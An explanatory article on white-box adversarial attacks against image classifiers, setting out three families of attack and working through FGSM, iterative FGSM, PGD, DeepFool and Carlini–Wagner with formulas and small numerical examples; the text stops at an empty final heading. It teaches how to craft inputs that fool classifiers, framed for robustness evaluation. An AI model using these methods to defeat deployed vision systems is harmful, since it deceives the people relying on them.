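# Target-distortion, target-success and target-optimality attacks: three families of white-box adversarial attacks

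## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person still sees what was there before. In the best-known case, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. The pattern changed each pixel value by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

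An adversarial attack is a procedure for producing adversarial examples. A white-box attack can read the model's parameters and compute gradients through it. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) sorts white-box attacks on image classifiers into three families: target distortion, target success and target optimality. The families differ in how they treat the classifier's error and the size of the change that causes it.

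### Scores, margin and decision boundary

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of h by w pixels has hw values, and a colour image has 3hw, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Researchers usually scale these values to between 0 and 1. An 8-bit image file stores 256 levels per value, so the smallest possible change is 1/255, about 0.004, and papers often give the size of a change as a multiple of that step, such as 8/255. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. Inception v3, a classifier for the larger photographs of the ImageNet collection, takes 268,203. An image with n values is a point in n-dimensional space, and altering the image moves the point. Every coordinate must stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image.

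The classifier uses this list to compute a score, called a logit, for each class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Most networks then apply the softmax function, which turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it doesn't change the prediction.

The margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit of any other class. If a photograph of a cat gets logits of 4.1 for cat, 3.6 for dog and −2.0 for ship, the margin is 0.5. An attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero.

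The decision boundary separates the regions of the space that belong to different classes. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines it as the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. An image's margin differs from its distance to the boundary. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by ten makes every margin ten times larger but doesn't move the boundary, so no image becomes harder to push across it.

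### The input gradient and white-box access

To lower the margin, an attacker needs to know which pixel values to raise and which to lower. The gradient of a loss with respect to the input provides this information. A loss is a single number computed from the logits and the true class, and its input gradient has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. Training also uses a gradient of the loss, but an attack changes the image instead of the network's parameters. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in ordinary training, computes the input gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

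Papers disagree about signs, which makes their formulas look more different than they are. Zhang and colleagues use a loss that is small when the true class loses, and their attacker lowers it. The simplest such loss equals the margin as long as the true class leads and equals zero afterwards. One step of a basic attack is then

x_new = clip(x − n(g)),

where g is the input gradient, n rescales it to the desired step length, and clip brings stray pixel values back to a permitted range. Goodfellow and colleagues start instead from the loss that training minimises. That loss is large when the true class loses, so their attacker raises it. A minus sign in front of the training loss turns one description into the other. From here on the attacker always lowers a loss that is small when the true class loses.

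NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters. The gradient attacks in the three families need only the network and its parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works inside, though it may be able to send inputs and read the outputs. NIST acknowledges that the white-box assumption is very strong, and says the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, add a practical reason. An attacker without access can train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original.

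The main advantage of white-box access is that the attacker can get the exact gradient with little computation. An attacker who sees only the value of the loss can estimate the gradient by changing each pixel value in turn and recording how the loss responds, but for Inception v3 each estimate takes 268,204 evaluations (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018, *Prior Convictions*). The white-box attacker needs only two queries, counting each forward or backward pass as one. Better estimation methods need far fewer queries than changing every pixel value. The best one in *Prior Convictions* averaged between 1,117 and 1,858 queries per successful attack, depending on how distortion was measured, and failed on 4.6% to 15.5% of images under a cap of 10,000 queries.

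An attack can work without a very accurate gradient. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave a one-step attack the correct direction for a randomly chosen fifth of the pixel values and a random direction for the rest. When the attack changed every value by 0.05, the classifier still misclassified more than 60% of the images.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the wrong class that the attacker chose. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that this distinction disappears when there are only two classes. It matters when there are a thousand. For example, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that ImageNet contains both Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. An untargeted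 attack may only swap one for the other, whereas a targeted attack may have to turn a dog into an aeroplane. One can build an untargeted attack by running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the smallest change. Carlini and Wagner regard ordinary untargeted attacks as a quicker and often less accurate way of doing this. Under the same sign convention, a targeted attacker also lowers a loss, which is small when the model predicts the chosen class.

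"Target" in "target distortion" means "aims at". The names of the three families are unrelated to whether an attack is targeted or untargeted, and a target-distortion attack can be either.

### Two ways to measure a change

Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one and r = x′ − x the difference between them. The distortion is the size of r, which papers on these attacks usually measure with one of two norms. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of r. The L∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the largest absolute value among the entries of r.

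In a greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels, changing one pixel by 0.5 gives L2 and L∞ distortions of 0.5. Changing all 10,000 pixels by 0.005 also gives an L2 distortion of 0.5, since √(10,000 × 0.005²) = 0.5, but the L∞ distortion is now 0.005, a hundred times smaller. An attack under an L∞ limit therefore tends to spread its change over the whole image, because once one pixel has changed by the limit, changing the others by the same amount doesn't increase the L∞ distortion.

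A change of ε to each of an image's n values has an L∞ norm of ε and an L2 norm of ε√n, so the ratio between the two norms grows with image size. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 photograph and about 16 on an input to Inception v3. An L2 norm is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the image.

Neither norm measures visibility well, because both ignore where in the image a change falls, and changes are easier to see in flat areas than in textured ones. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, report that L2 distance can overstate or understate a visible change. Slightly shifting or rotating a CIFAR-10 photograph hardly alters its look but can give an L2 distance above 15. In two sets of altered photographs, all at an L2 distance of 6 from their originals,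 people named the object correctly 89% of the time in one set and 57% in the other.

Undefended classifiers fail at distortions well below those that people notice. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) gives a rough sense of the scale. In its study, 330 people judged whether photographs of birds had been tampered with. They did poorly at an L∞ distortion of 1/255, caught most altered images at 4/255, and caught over 80% at 8/255. They had seen examples and knew what to look for, so a casual viewer would presumably catch fewer. On the same photographs, an undefended network's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 0.15% at 1/255.

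### The distance to a linear boundary

The distance from an image to the decision boundary can be derived in a few lines for a linear classifier, but there is no known formula for most classifiers. Much of the design of later attacks is based on the linear formula.

Let there be two classes, and let f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and the sign of f(x) decides the class. Here f(x) plays the part of the margin. Suppose the true class is the positive one and f(x) > 0. Adding r to the image gives

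f(x + r) = f(x) + w·r,

so reaching the boundary requires w·r = −f(x). The question is how short r can be. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·r| is at most ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, and therefore

‖r‖₂ ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

The perturbation r attains the bound when it points directly opposite to w, with r = −f(x)w/‖w‖₂². This is the perpendicular from x to the boundary, and *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds its attack on this closed form.

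The same argument works for L∞ with Hölder's inequality, which bounds |w·r| by ‖w‖₁‖r‖∞, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The least distortion is |f(x)|/‖w‖₁, and the best r moves every pixel value by that amount, each against the sign of its weight. The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the change. L1 is the dual of L∞, and L2 is its own dual. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) describes the distance geometrically, as the radius at which a ball growing around the image first touches the boundary. The ball is round under L2 and a cube under L∞.

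If w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 1, then ‖w‖₂ = 5 and the L2 distance to the boundary is 1/5 = 0.2, reached by r = (−0.12, −0.16). For L∞, ‖w‖₁ = 7 and the distance is 1/7, about 0.143, reached by r = (−1/7, −1/7). Each perturbation is slightly larger than necessary in the other norm, since the first has an L∞ norm of 0.16 and the second an L2 norm of about 0.202. Both reach exactly the boundary, where f is zero, so causing an error requires a slightly larger perturbation.

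With more than two classes, there is one such boundary for each wrong class. The distance to it is the gap between the correct class's score and the wrong class's score, divided by the norm of the difference between their weight lists. The smallest of these distances is the size of the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the nearest boundary may not be that of the second-placed class. If the second-placed class trails by 1 with a weight difference of norm 5, its boundary is 0.2 away. If the third-placed class trails by 2 with a weight difference of norm 20, its boundary is only 0.1 away.

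The L∞ formula also shows why tiny changes can be enough. If n weights have an average magnitude of m, then ‖w‖₁ = mn, which grows with the number of pixel values. With f(x) = 5 and m = 0.01, the distance is about 0.16 for an image the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and about 0.002 for one the size of an Inception v3 input. The second distance is less than half the smallest step in an 8-bit file. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument and tested it on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel value by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. Wiyatno and colleagues list this as one of several explanations that are still debated.

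A network's boundary is curved, however, and its input gradient changes from point to point, so the formula is only a local approximation. The true minimum distortion that changes an image's classification, written d*, is usually unknown.

Every attack trades off error against distortion. Error is whether the classifier gets the altered image wrong or, over many images, how often it does. In the small example above, an attacker with an L2 allowance of 0.1 can lower f from 1 to 0.5 at most, so the classifier stays right. With any allowance over 0.2, the attacker can always make it wrong. Against a network, the attacker cannot determine this threshold directly. If an attack fails within its allowance, there may be no misclassified image that close to the original, or the search may have missed one.

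## The three families and the problem each one sets

Zhang and colleagues sort white-box attacks into three families by the attacker's goal. In a target-distortion attack, the attacker fixes the size of the change and tries to cause an error. In a target-success attack, the attacker requires an error and accepts whatever size of change it takes. In a target-optimality attack, the attacker looks for the smallest change that causes an error.

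### The 2019 classification

A target-distortion attack takes a distortion budget ε as an input and tries to cause an error without exceeding it. Zhang and colleagues give two early examples. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step based on the signs of the input gradient, and its iterative version, I-FGSM, takes several smaller steps. The measure for this family is the success probability P_suc as a function of ε, where P_suc is the share of images on which the attack causes an error.

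A target-success attack continues until the classifier gets the image wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe these attacks as always succeeding, though possibly with a large distortion. Their example is DeepFool, which repeatedly moves the image to a linear estimate of the boundary until the prediction changes. If every attack succeeds, P_suc cannot separate a good attack from a bad one, so the measure is the expected distortion D̄, the average size of the change. Guaranteed success assumes that the attack can run for as long as it needs. A working program also needs a limit on the number of steps, and it can reach that limit before the classifier makes an error.

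A target-optimality attack tries to cause an error with the least possible distortion. Two examples are Szegedy and colleagues' attack, which uses the general-purpose optimisation algorithm L-BFGS, and the later attack by Carlini and Wagner. Both minimise a weighted sum of distortion and loss. According to Zhang and colleagues, these attacks typically require more computation than those of the other families. Zhang and colleagues define no separate measure for this family, and report both P_suc and D̄ for it in their experiments.

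| Family | What the attacker fixes | What can vary | Examples | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target distortion | the budget ε | whether the classifier errs | FGSM, I-FGSM | P_suc as a function of ε |
| Target success | an error | the distortion | DeepFool | D̄ |
| Target optimality | an error | the distortion, which the attack minimises | L-BFGS attack, Carlini–Wagner | none of its own; P_suc and D̄ together |

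The classification depends on the problem an attack's procedure solves, which may differ from what its designers wanted. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted DeepFool to find the smallest change that causes an error, which is how they define an adversarial perturbation. But they acknowledge that it works greedily and may not converge to that change. Zhang and colleagues classify DeepFool as a target-success attack because nothing in its procedure minimises distortion once the prediction has changed.

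Zhang and colleagues kept the three families unchanged in the November 2020 journal version of their paper, although the same four researchers had also divided attacks into two groups in *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019).

### Three optimisation problems

As before, x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and ℓ(x′) is a loss that is small when the model scores another class above the true class. In each problem, x′ must be a valid image.

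Target distortion: minimise ℓ(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Target success: find any x′ that the classifier gets wrong.

Target optimality: minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to the classifier getting x′ wrong.

Zhang and colleagues write out only the target-optimality problem. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, states the target-distortion problem in the form above. It calls attacks on this problem "fixed-budget" and attacks that seek the least distortion "minimum-norm". The target-success problem follows from the verbal definition. It has a condition to meet but no quantity to minimise, so a barely altered image and a heavily altered one solve it equally well.

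Target distortion minimises error under a constraint on distortion, while target optimality minimises distortion under a constraint on error. The two problems generally have different solutions. With a large distortion budget, the target-distortion solution tends to lie deep inside a wrong class's region, because the loss can keep falling after the prediction has changed. The target-optimality solution tends to lie right at the boundary.

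### When an error exists within the budget

Despite their different solutions, these two problems are closely linked. Write m(x′) for the margin at x′, B(ε) for the set of valid images within distance ε of x, and M(ε) for the smallest margin in B(ε). As before, d* is the distance from x to the nearest misclassified image. Then

B(ε) contains a misclassified image if and only if M(ε) ≤ 0, which holds exactly when d* ≤ ε.

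The proof counts a tie between the true class and another class as an error, as does *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023). The misclassified images then form a closed and bounded set, so one of them is nearest to x, provided that the classifier gets some valid image wrong. If ties counted as correct, there would be no nearest misclassified image, because misclassified images could get ever closer to the boundary without reaching it.

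Suppose first that M(ε) ≤ 0. The margin is continuous and B(ε) is closed and bounded, so some image in B(ε) has margin M(ε). The classifier misclassifies that image, which lies within ε of x. The nearest misclassified image is at least as close, so d* ≤ ε.

Now suppose d* ≤ ε. The nearest misclassified image then lies in B(ε), and its margin is zero or less. Since M(ε) is the smallest margin in B(ε), M(ε) ≤ 0.

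As the ball grows, its smallest margin, M(ε), can only fall or stay the same. It equals the original image's margin at ε = 0 and first reaches zero at ε = d*. For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 1, M(ε) = 1 − 5ε under the L2 norm if pixel limits don't restrict the perturbation, so it reaches zero at the distance of 0.2 found earlier.

The proof requires the attacker to minimise the margin, and the link does not hold for some other losses. Suppose a ball contains one image with class probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 and another with 0.45, 0.55 and 0, where the first number belongs to the true class. An attacker who minimises the probability of the true class chooses the first image, which the classifier still gets right, while minimising the margin leads to the second, which it gets wrong. This cannot happen with two classes, because a lower probability for one class means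 a higher probability for the other.

### What perfect solvers would provide

An attacker with a perfect solver for the target-distortion problem could find d* by binary search. At each budget tried, d* is no larger than the budget if the solver finds an error, and larger otherwise. Each run halves the remaining interval, so ten runs narrow an interval of length 1 to less than 0.001. A perfect target-optimality solver finds d* in one run, and comparing d* with any budget ε then shows whether an error exists within that budget.

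Perfect target-distortion and target-optimality solvers would therefore give the same information about where errors exist. Over a set of images, either one would produce the classifier's ideal robustness curve, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of images whose minimal distortion exceeds ε, for every ε. The target-distortion solver would also show how far below zero the margin can go within a larger budget, which d* doesn't reveal. A perfect target-success solver would provide much less information, since it could return any misclassified image at any distance.

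Researchers have built exact solvers for small networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex, a program that either proves that no adversarial example lies within a given distance or returns one. They ran a binary search over the distance, starting from an adversarial example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack and stopping when the remaining interval was shorter than 0.001. Although their handwritten-digit classifier had fewer than 100 hidden neurons, only 38 of the 90 searches on the undefended network under L∞ finished before timing out. In those 38, the average minimal distortion was 0.038, compared with 0.042 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

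Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, solved the fixed-budget version for a larger digit classifier trained to resist attacks. At an L∞ budget of 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. They also point out that such a solver can find the minimum distortion through binary search over the budget.

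Exact solutions are usually infeasible to compute for large networks. Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) cites an earlier proof that verifying the robustness of such networks is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The paper adds that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee an approximation within a factor of about ln n of the minimum L1 distortion for a network of n neurons.

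The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand ReLUs for the main exact formulations, yet Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000. Their method first identifies the ReLUs that stay on or stay off throughout the ball and removes them from the hard part of the problem. So the number of ReLUs that can switch within the ball is probably a better guide to difficulty than the total.

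### Why approximate solvers differ

The attacks in all three families are approximate solvers. They follow gradients from one image to the next and examine only a tiny part of the ball. Any misclassified image they find proves that d* is no larger than that image's distance from the original. If an attack fails, the ball may still contain a misclassified image.

This asymmetry weakens the binary search. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) estimates minimum distortion with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative target-distortion attack, lowering the budget after each success and raising it after each failure. Because PGD can fail at a budget where an error exists, the result is only an upper bound on d*. Scionis and colleagues note that minimum-norm attacks also return upper bounds. These attacks follow different paths, so two of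 them can give different distances for the same image.

Liang and colleagues tested how well approximate solutions to the two problems agree. They used a general-purpose solver to estimate the minimum distortion for 60 CIFAR-10 images, then ran the same solver on the target-distortion problem with budgets of 0.8 and 1.2 times each estimate. If both problems had been solved exactly, the classifier's accuracy would have been 100% at the smaller budget and 0% at the larger. For the two less common norms in the test, accuracy was 98.33% and 13% under L1.5, and 93.33% and 1% under L8.

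Both kinds of mistake appear in these numbers. An error at 0.8 times the estimate means the estimate was at least 25% too high. A failure at 1.2 times the estimate means the solver missed an error despite having already found one closer to the original image. Liang and colleagues reasonably conclude that their solver handles both problems fairly well, but its answers do not match each other as exact answers would.

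Iterative attacks can miss the smallest distortion partly because gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Carlini and colleagues found many cases in which the true minimum distortion was 30% or 40% lower than the best an iterative attack found. The attack converged to the true minimum when they started it with a small step in that direction, but random first steps did not help much.

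### An example with a curved boundary

A classifier with two input values and two classes is enough to show these differences. Let its score be

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₁ − x₂²,

where f plays the part of the margin, and the classifier makes an error when f is below zero. The original image is the point (0, 0.1), where f = 1 − 0 − 0.01 = 0.99. The decision boundary is the parabola x₁ = 1 − x₂². It crosses the horizontal axis at x₁ = 1 and bends back to the left above and below that point.

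To find the minimum L2 distortion, write t for the height x₂ of a point on the boundary. The point is then (1 − t², t), and its squared distance from the original is

D²(t) = (1 − t²)² + (t − 0.1)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives −4t(1 − t²) + 2(t − 0.1) = 0, which simplifies to

2t³ − t − 0.1 = 0.

This equation has three solutions, at t ≈ 0.753, −0.102 and −0.650. The first gives x₁ = 1 − 0.753² ≈ 0.434 (rounding only at the end) and a distance of √(0.434² + 0.653²) ≈ 0.784. This is the global minimum, so d* ≈ 0.784, and the nearest boundary point is about (0.434, 0.753). Any step across the boundary from there, however small, makes f negative.

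The result satisfies a condition stated in *Revisiting DeepFool*, that the smallest perturbation must be parallel to the gradient of f at the boundary point where it ends. The gradient there is (−1, −2t) ≈ (−1, −1.505), and the perturbation is (0.434, 0.653), which is −0.434 times the gradient.

The solution at t ≈ −0.650 is a local minimum at the boundary point (0.577, −0.650), with a distance of 0.947. A search that stays near this point ends with 21% more distortion than necessary. The remaining solution, at t ≈ −0.102, is a local maximum, with a distance of 1.010. If both values had to stay between 0 and 1, as in a real image, the local minimum would be excluded but the true minimum would remain.

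The minimum is smaller under L∞. Within a square around the original, the score is lowest at the upper right corner, so both values should rise by the same amount d. Solving 1 − d − (0.1 + d)² = 0 gives d ≈ 0.562, at the point (0.562, 0.662).

Even exact L2 solutions to the three problems differ here. With a budget of 1, the target-distortion solution is about (0.450, 0.993), where f ≈ −0.436. It uses the whole budget, 28% more distortion than an error requires. Both this point and (1, 0.1), where f is only −0.01 and the distortion is also 1, solve the target-success problem. The target-optimality solution is the boundary point at distortion 0.784. A binary search over budgets with a perfect target-distortion solver would approach the same value. It would find no error at budgets of 0.5 and 0.75, errors at 0.875 and 0.8125, and none at 0.78125, which places d* between 0.781 and 0.813.

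Against a linear classifier, attacks from the three families would differ only in where they stop along the same line. The best L2 perturbation always points directly opposite to the weight vector w, so the budget changes its length but not its direction. The gradient is the same everywhere, so computing it once gives any of the attacks the best direction, as long as the attack adapts it to the chosen norm. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging L∞ change.

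On the curved boundary, the best direction changes with the budget. At the original point, f falls fastest in a direction 11° above the horizontal. The lowest score within a distance of 0.5 lies at 40°, and the lowest within a distance of 1 lies at 63°. The nearest boundary point is at 56°. An attacker who keeps to the initial direction crosses the boundary at (0.919, 0.284), which is 0.938 from the start and 20% farther than the nearest boundary point. To reach the boundary at a closer point, the attack must change direction along the way, and procedures differ in how they do this.

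Boundaries of real networks are less curved than the parabola in most directions. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) measured curvature near natural images and found the boundary almost flat along the large majority of directions and strongly curved along a few. Many of the curved directions were shared between images. The parabola therefore resembles a two-dimensional slice along one of the few curved directions, while a slice in random directions would usually show a nearly straight boundary.

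## Fixing the distortion: FGSM, I-FGSM and projected gradient descent

The best direction for a target-distortion attack changes with the distortion budget when the boundary is curved, so the result depends on how often the attack recomputes the gradient. FGSM computes the gradient once, while I-FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD) recompute it after every small step, which takes more computation but finds errors that a single step misses.

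### One step: FGSM

Let g be the input gradient of the attacker's loss ℓ at the original image x. Close to x the loss is approximately linear:

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·r.

FGSM minimises the right-hand side over all perturbations r whose entries lie between −ε and ε. This is the linear classifier's problem again, with g in place of the weights w. The solution moves every pixel value by ε against the sign of its gradient entry, so

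r = −ε sign(g),

and the linearised loss falls by ε‖g‖₁. No other perturbation in the ball lowers it further. Pixel limits don't change this. Each pixel value contributes a separate term to g·r, and clipping a value that leaves the range from 0 to 1 gives the best permitted value for that term.

The L2 version of the same calculation gives r = −εg/‖g‖₂ and a predicted fall of ε‖g‖₂. This step changes each pixel value in proportion to its gradient entry, whereas FGSM changes every pixel value with a nonzero gradient by the same magnitude.

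Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM in 2014 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.25, a simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a maxout neural network got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network for CIFAR-10 got 87.15% wrong at ε = 0.1. These figures are mainly of historical interest. A change of 0.25 is about 64 of the 256 levels in an image file. The researchers justified this by noting that MNIST digits are almost pure black and white. They also rescaled the CIFAR-10 images, so their 0.1 isn't comparable with a budget such as 8/255.

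Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to produce minimal perturbations. FGSM solves the linearised problem exactly, but the network's actual loss can diverge from the linear approximation well before the perturbation reaches ε.

### Many small steps: I-FGSM

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the iterative version of FGSM in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* and called it the basic iterative method (BIM).

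1. Start from the original image, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the input gradient gₖ at the current image xₖ.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α against the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Project the result onto the ball: if a value now differs from the original by more than ε, set it to the nearest value that doesn't.
5. Clip every value to the valid pixel range.
6. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of iterations is over.

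The full update is x_{k+1} = clip(proj(xₖ − α sign(gₖ))). If ε = 8 and a pixel starts at 250 on the scale from 0 to 255, the projection allows values from 242 to 258, and clipping lowers the upper limit to 255. The order of the two operations makes no difference here because each restricts a pixel value to an interval.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, the smallest possible change to a pixel value in an 8-bit image, and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations. That means 10 iterations for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, a few more than a pixel value needs to reach the edge of the ball. They state that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification.

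In tests on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM halved Inception v3's accuracy at ε = 2. Accuracy barely fell further as ε rose to 32, and it approached zero only near ε = 128, when the noise had made the images unrecognisable to people too. I-FGSM reduced accuracy more than FGSM at every ε below 48. A targeted variant, which steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, caused the classifier to mislabel most images even at fairly small ε.

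FGSM's long plateau would be expected if the linear approximation holds only close to the image, since a bigger step keeps following the same direction even where it is no longer the best.

### PGD, its L2 version and random starts

In optimisation, projected gradient descent (PGD) means taking a gradient step and then returning to the permitted set. Many papers use "PGD" to mean I-FGSM, while others reserve it for I-FGSM with a random starting point.

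The L2 version, which Zhang and colleagues call PGD₂ in *Walking on the Edge*, replaces the sign with the gradient scaled to length 1:

x_{k+1} = clip(proj(xₖ − α gₖ/‖gₖ‖₂)).

If the perturbation r is longer than ε, PGD₂ projects it back onto the ball of radius ε by multiplying every entry by ε/‖r‖₂. Clipping afterwards can only move pixel values closer to the original, so the image stays inside the ball, although its distortion may end up below ε.

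The L∞ version may not need the sign, despite its popularity. For a single step, the sign exactly solves the linear approximation of the problem, but over many steps it discards information, because a pixel value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) raises this objection, while acknowledging earlier experiments in which signed gradients clearly beat raw ones in FGSM.

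A random start places the first image somewhere in the ball instead of at x, and the attacker can repeat the run from several such points and keep the best result. The steps then have to be large enough to cross the whole ball. Forty steps of ε/40 can take a pixel value from the original to the edge of the ball, but a value that starts at one edge has to move 2ε to reach the other. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) doubles the step size for random starts for this reason.

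In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much PGD's results depend on its starting point. For each of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball until the loss stopped changing. The runs ended roughly as far apart as random points in the ball, yet their final losses were nearly the same, without outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find points with much higher loss than PGD does. They conceded that isolated points with higher loss could exist where gradient methods rarely reach them.

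### The attacks on the curved boundary

The two-dimensional classifier from the previous section, f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₁ − x₂² with the original at (0, 0.1), shows when iteration matters. Its gradient is (−1, −2x₂), which equals (−1, −0.2) at the original. The calculations below ignore pixel limits.

Under L∞, FGSM raises both values by ε, which is the best possible change, so it succeeds at any budget above the minimum distortion of about 0.562. One step is enough because both gradient entries stay negative throughout. The linear distance formula still greatly overestimates the minimum distortion, giving 0.99/1.2 = 0.825, because it doesn't account for how fast x₂² grows.

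Under L2 the single step fails. With a budget of 0.85 it goes from (0, 0.1) to about (0.833, 0.267), where f ≈ 0.095, so the classifier is still right. Yet the nearest boundary point is only 0.784 away. PGD₂ with the same budget and steps of 0.4 finds an error on its fifth step:

| Step | Image | Distortion | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.1) | 0 | 0.990 |
| 1 | (0.392, 0.178) | 0.400 | 0.576 |
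| 2 | (0.769, 0.313) | 0.798 | 0.133 |
| 3 | (0.794, 0.404) | 0.850 | 0.043 |
| 4 | (0.759, 0.482) | 0.850 | 0.008 |
| 5 | (0.719, 0.553) | 0.850 | −0.025 |

The third step would have ended at a distance of 1.187, but the projection pulled the image back to 0.85. From then on, the image moves along the circle towards lower scores. If the run continues, the image approaches (0.440, 0.828), where f ≈ −0.124, the lowest score in the ball.

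Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the fall in the margin in a way that fits this example in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. The linear prediction for one step is a fall of 0.85 × ‖g‖₂ ≈ 0.867, and the actual fall is slightly larger, at 0.895. Iteration adds up to another 0.220, which they call drift and express as a fraction of the predicted fall, here 0.25. The attack needs this drift to succeed because the original margin is 0.99.

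The iteration can fail from a different starting point. From (0, −0.5), which also lies in the ball, it moves toward the lower arm of the parabola and settles near (0.599, −0.503), where f ≈ 0.148. It never succeeds, because no boundary point on that side is closer than 0.947. An attacker can try several starting points and needs only one that leads to the upper arm.

### The choice of loss

FGSM and PGD work with any loss that has a usable gradient. Early attacks mostly used the cross-entropy loss from training. In the sign convention used here, they lowered log p, where p is the probability the model gives the true class. *Walking on the Edge* warns that log p is mostly flat inside the true class's region. Its derivative is 1 − p with respect to the true class's logit and −pᵢ with respect to the logit of another class i. When the model is very confident in the true class, these derivatives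 are all close to zero.

Taking the sign of the gradient or scaling it to length 1 makes up for a small gradient, but not for one that the computer has rounded to zero. If the true class's logit is 110 higher than every other, the other classes get probabilities of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is below the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format, about 10⁻⁴⁵. These probabilities round to zero, so the gradient vanishes and PGD stays where it is.

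*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrates this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every gradient entry was zero, and PGD had hardly any effect. After dividing the logits by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, Croce and Hein got a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness from the same attack.

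Using the margin as the loss avoids the exponentials. Croce and Hein also proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For the earlier cat photograph, with logits of 4.1, 3.6 and −2.0, the DLR is 0.5/6.1 ≈ 0.08, and multiplying all three logits by ten does not change it. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps cross-entropy but first rescales the logits by a factor that minimises the worst-case rounding error. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this loss produced stronger attacks than plain cross-entropy, the margin or DLR.

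The loss can matter more than the details of the iteration. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the best fixed-step version of PGD left 43 defended models with an average accuracy of 54.84% using cross-entropy, 50.42% using the margin and 50.47% using DLR. Their improved algorithm, described below, lowered each average by one or two points.

### What a failure can mean

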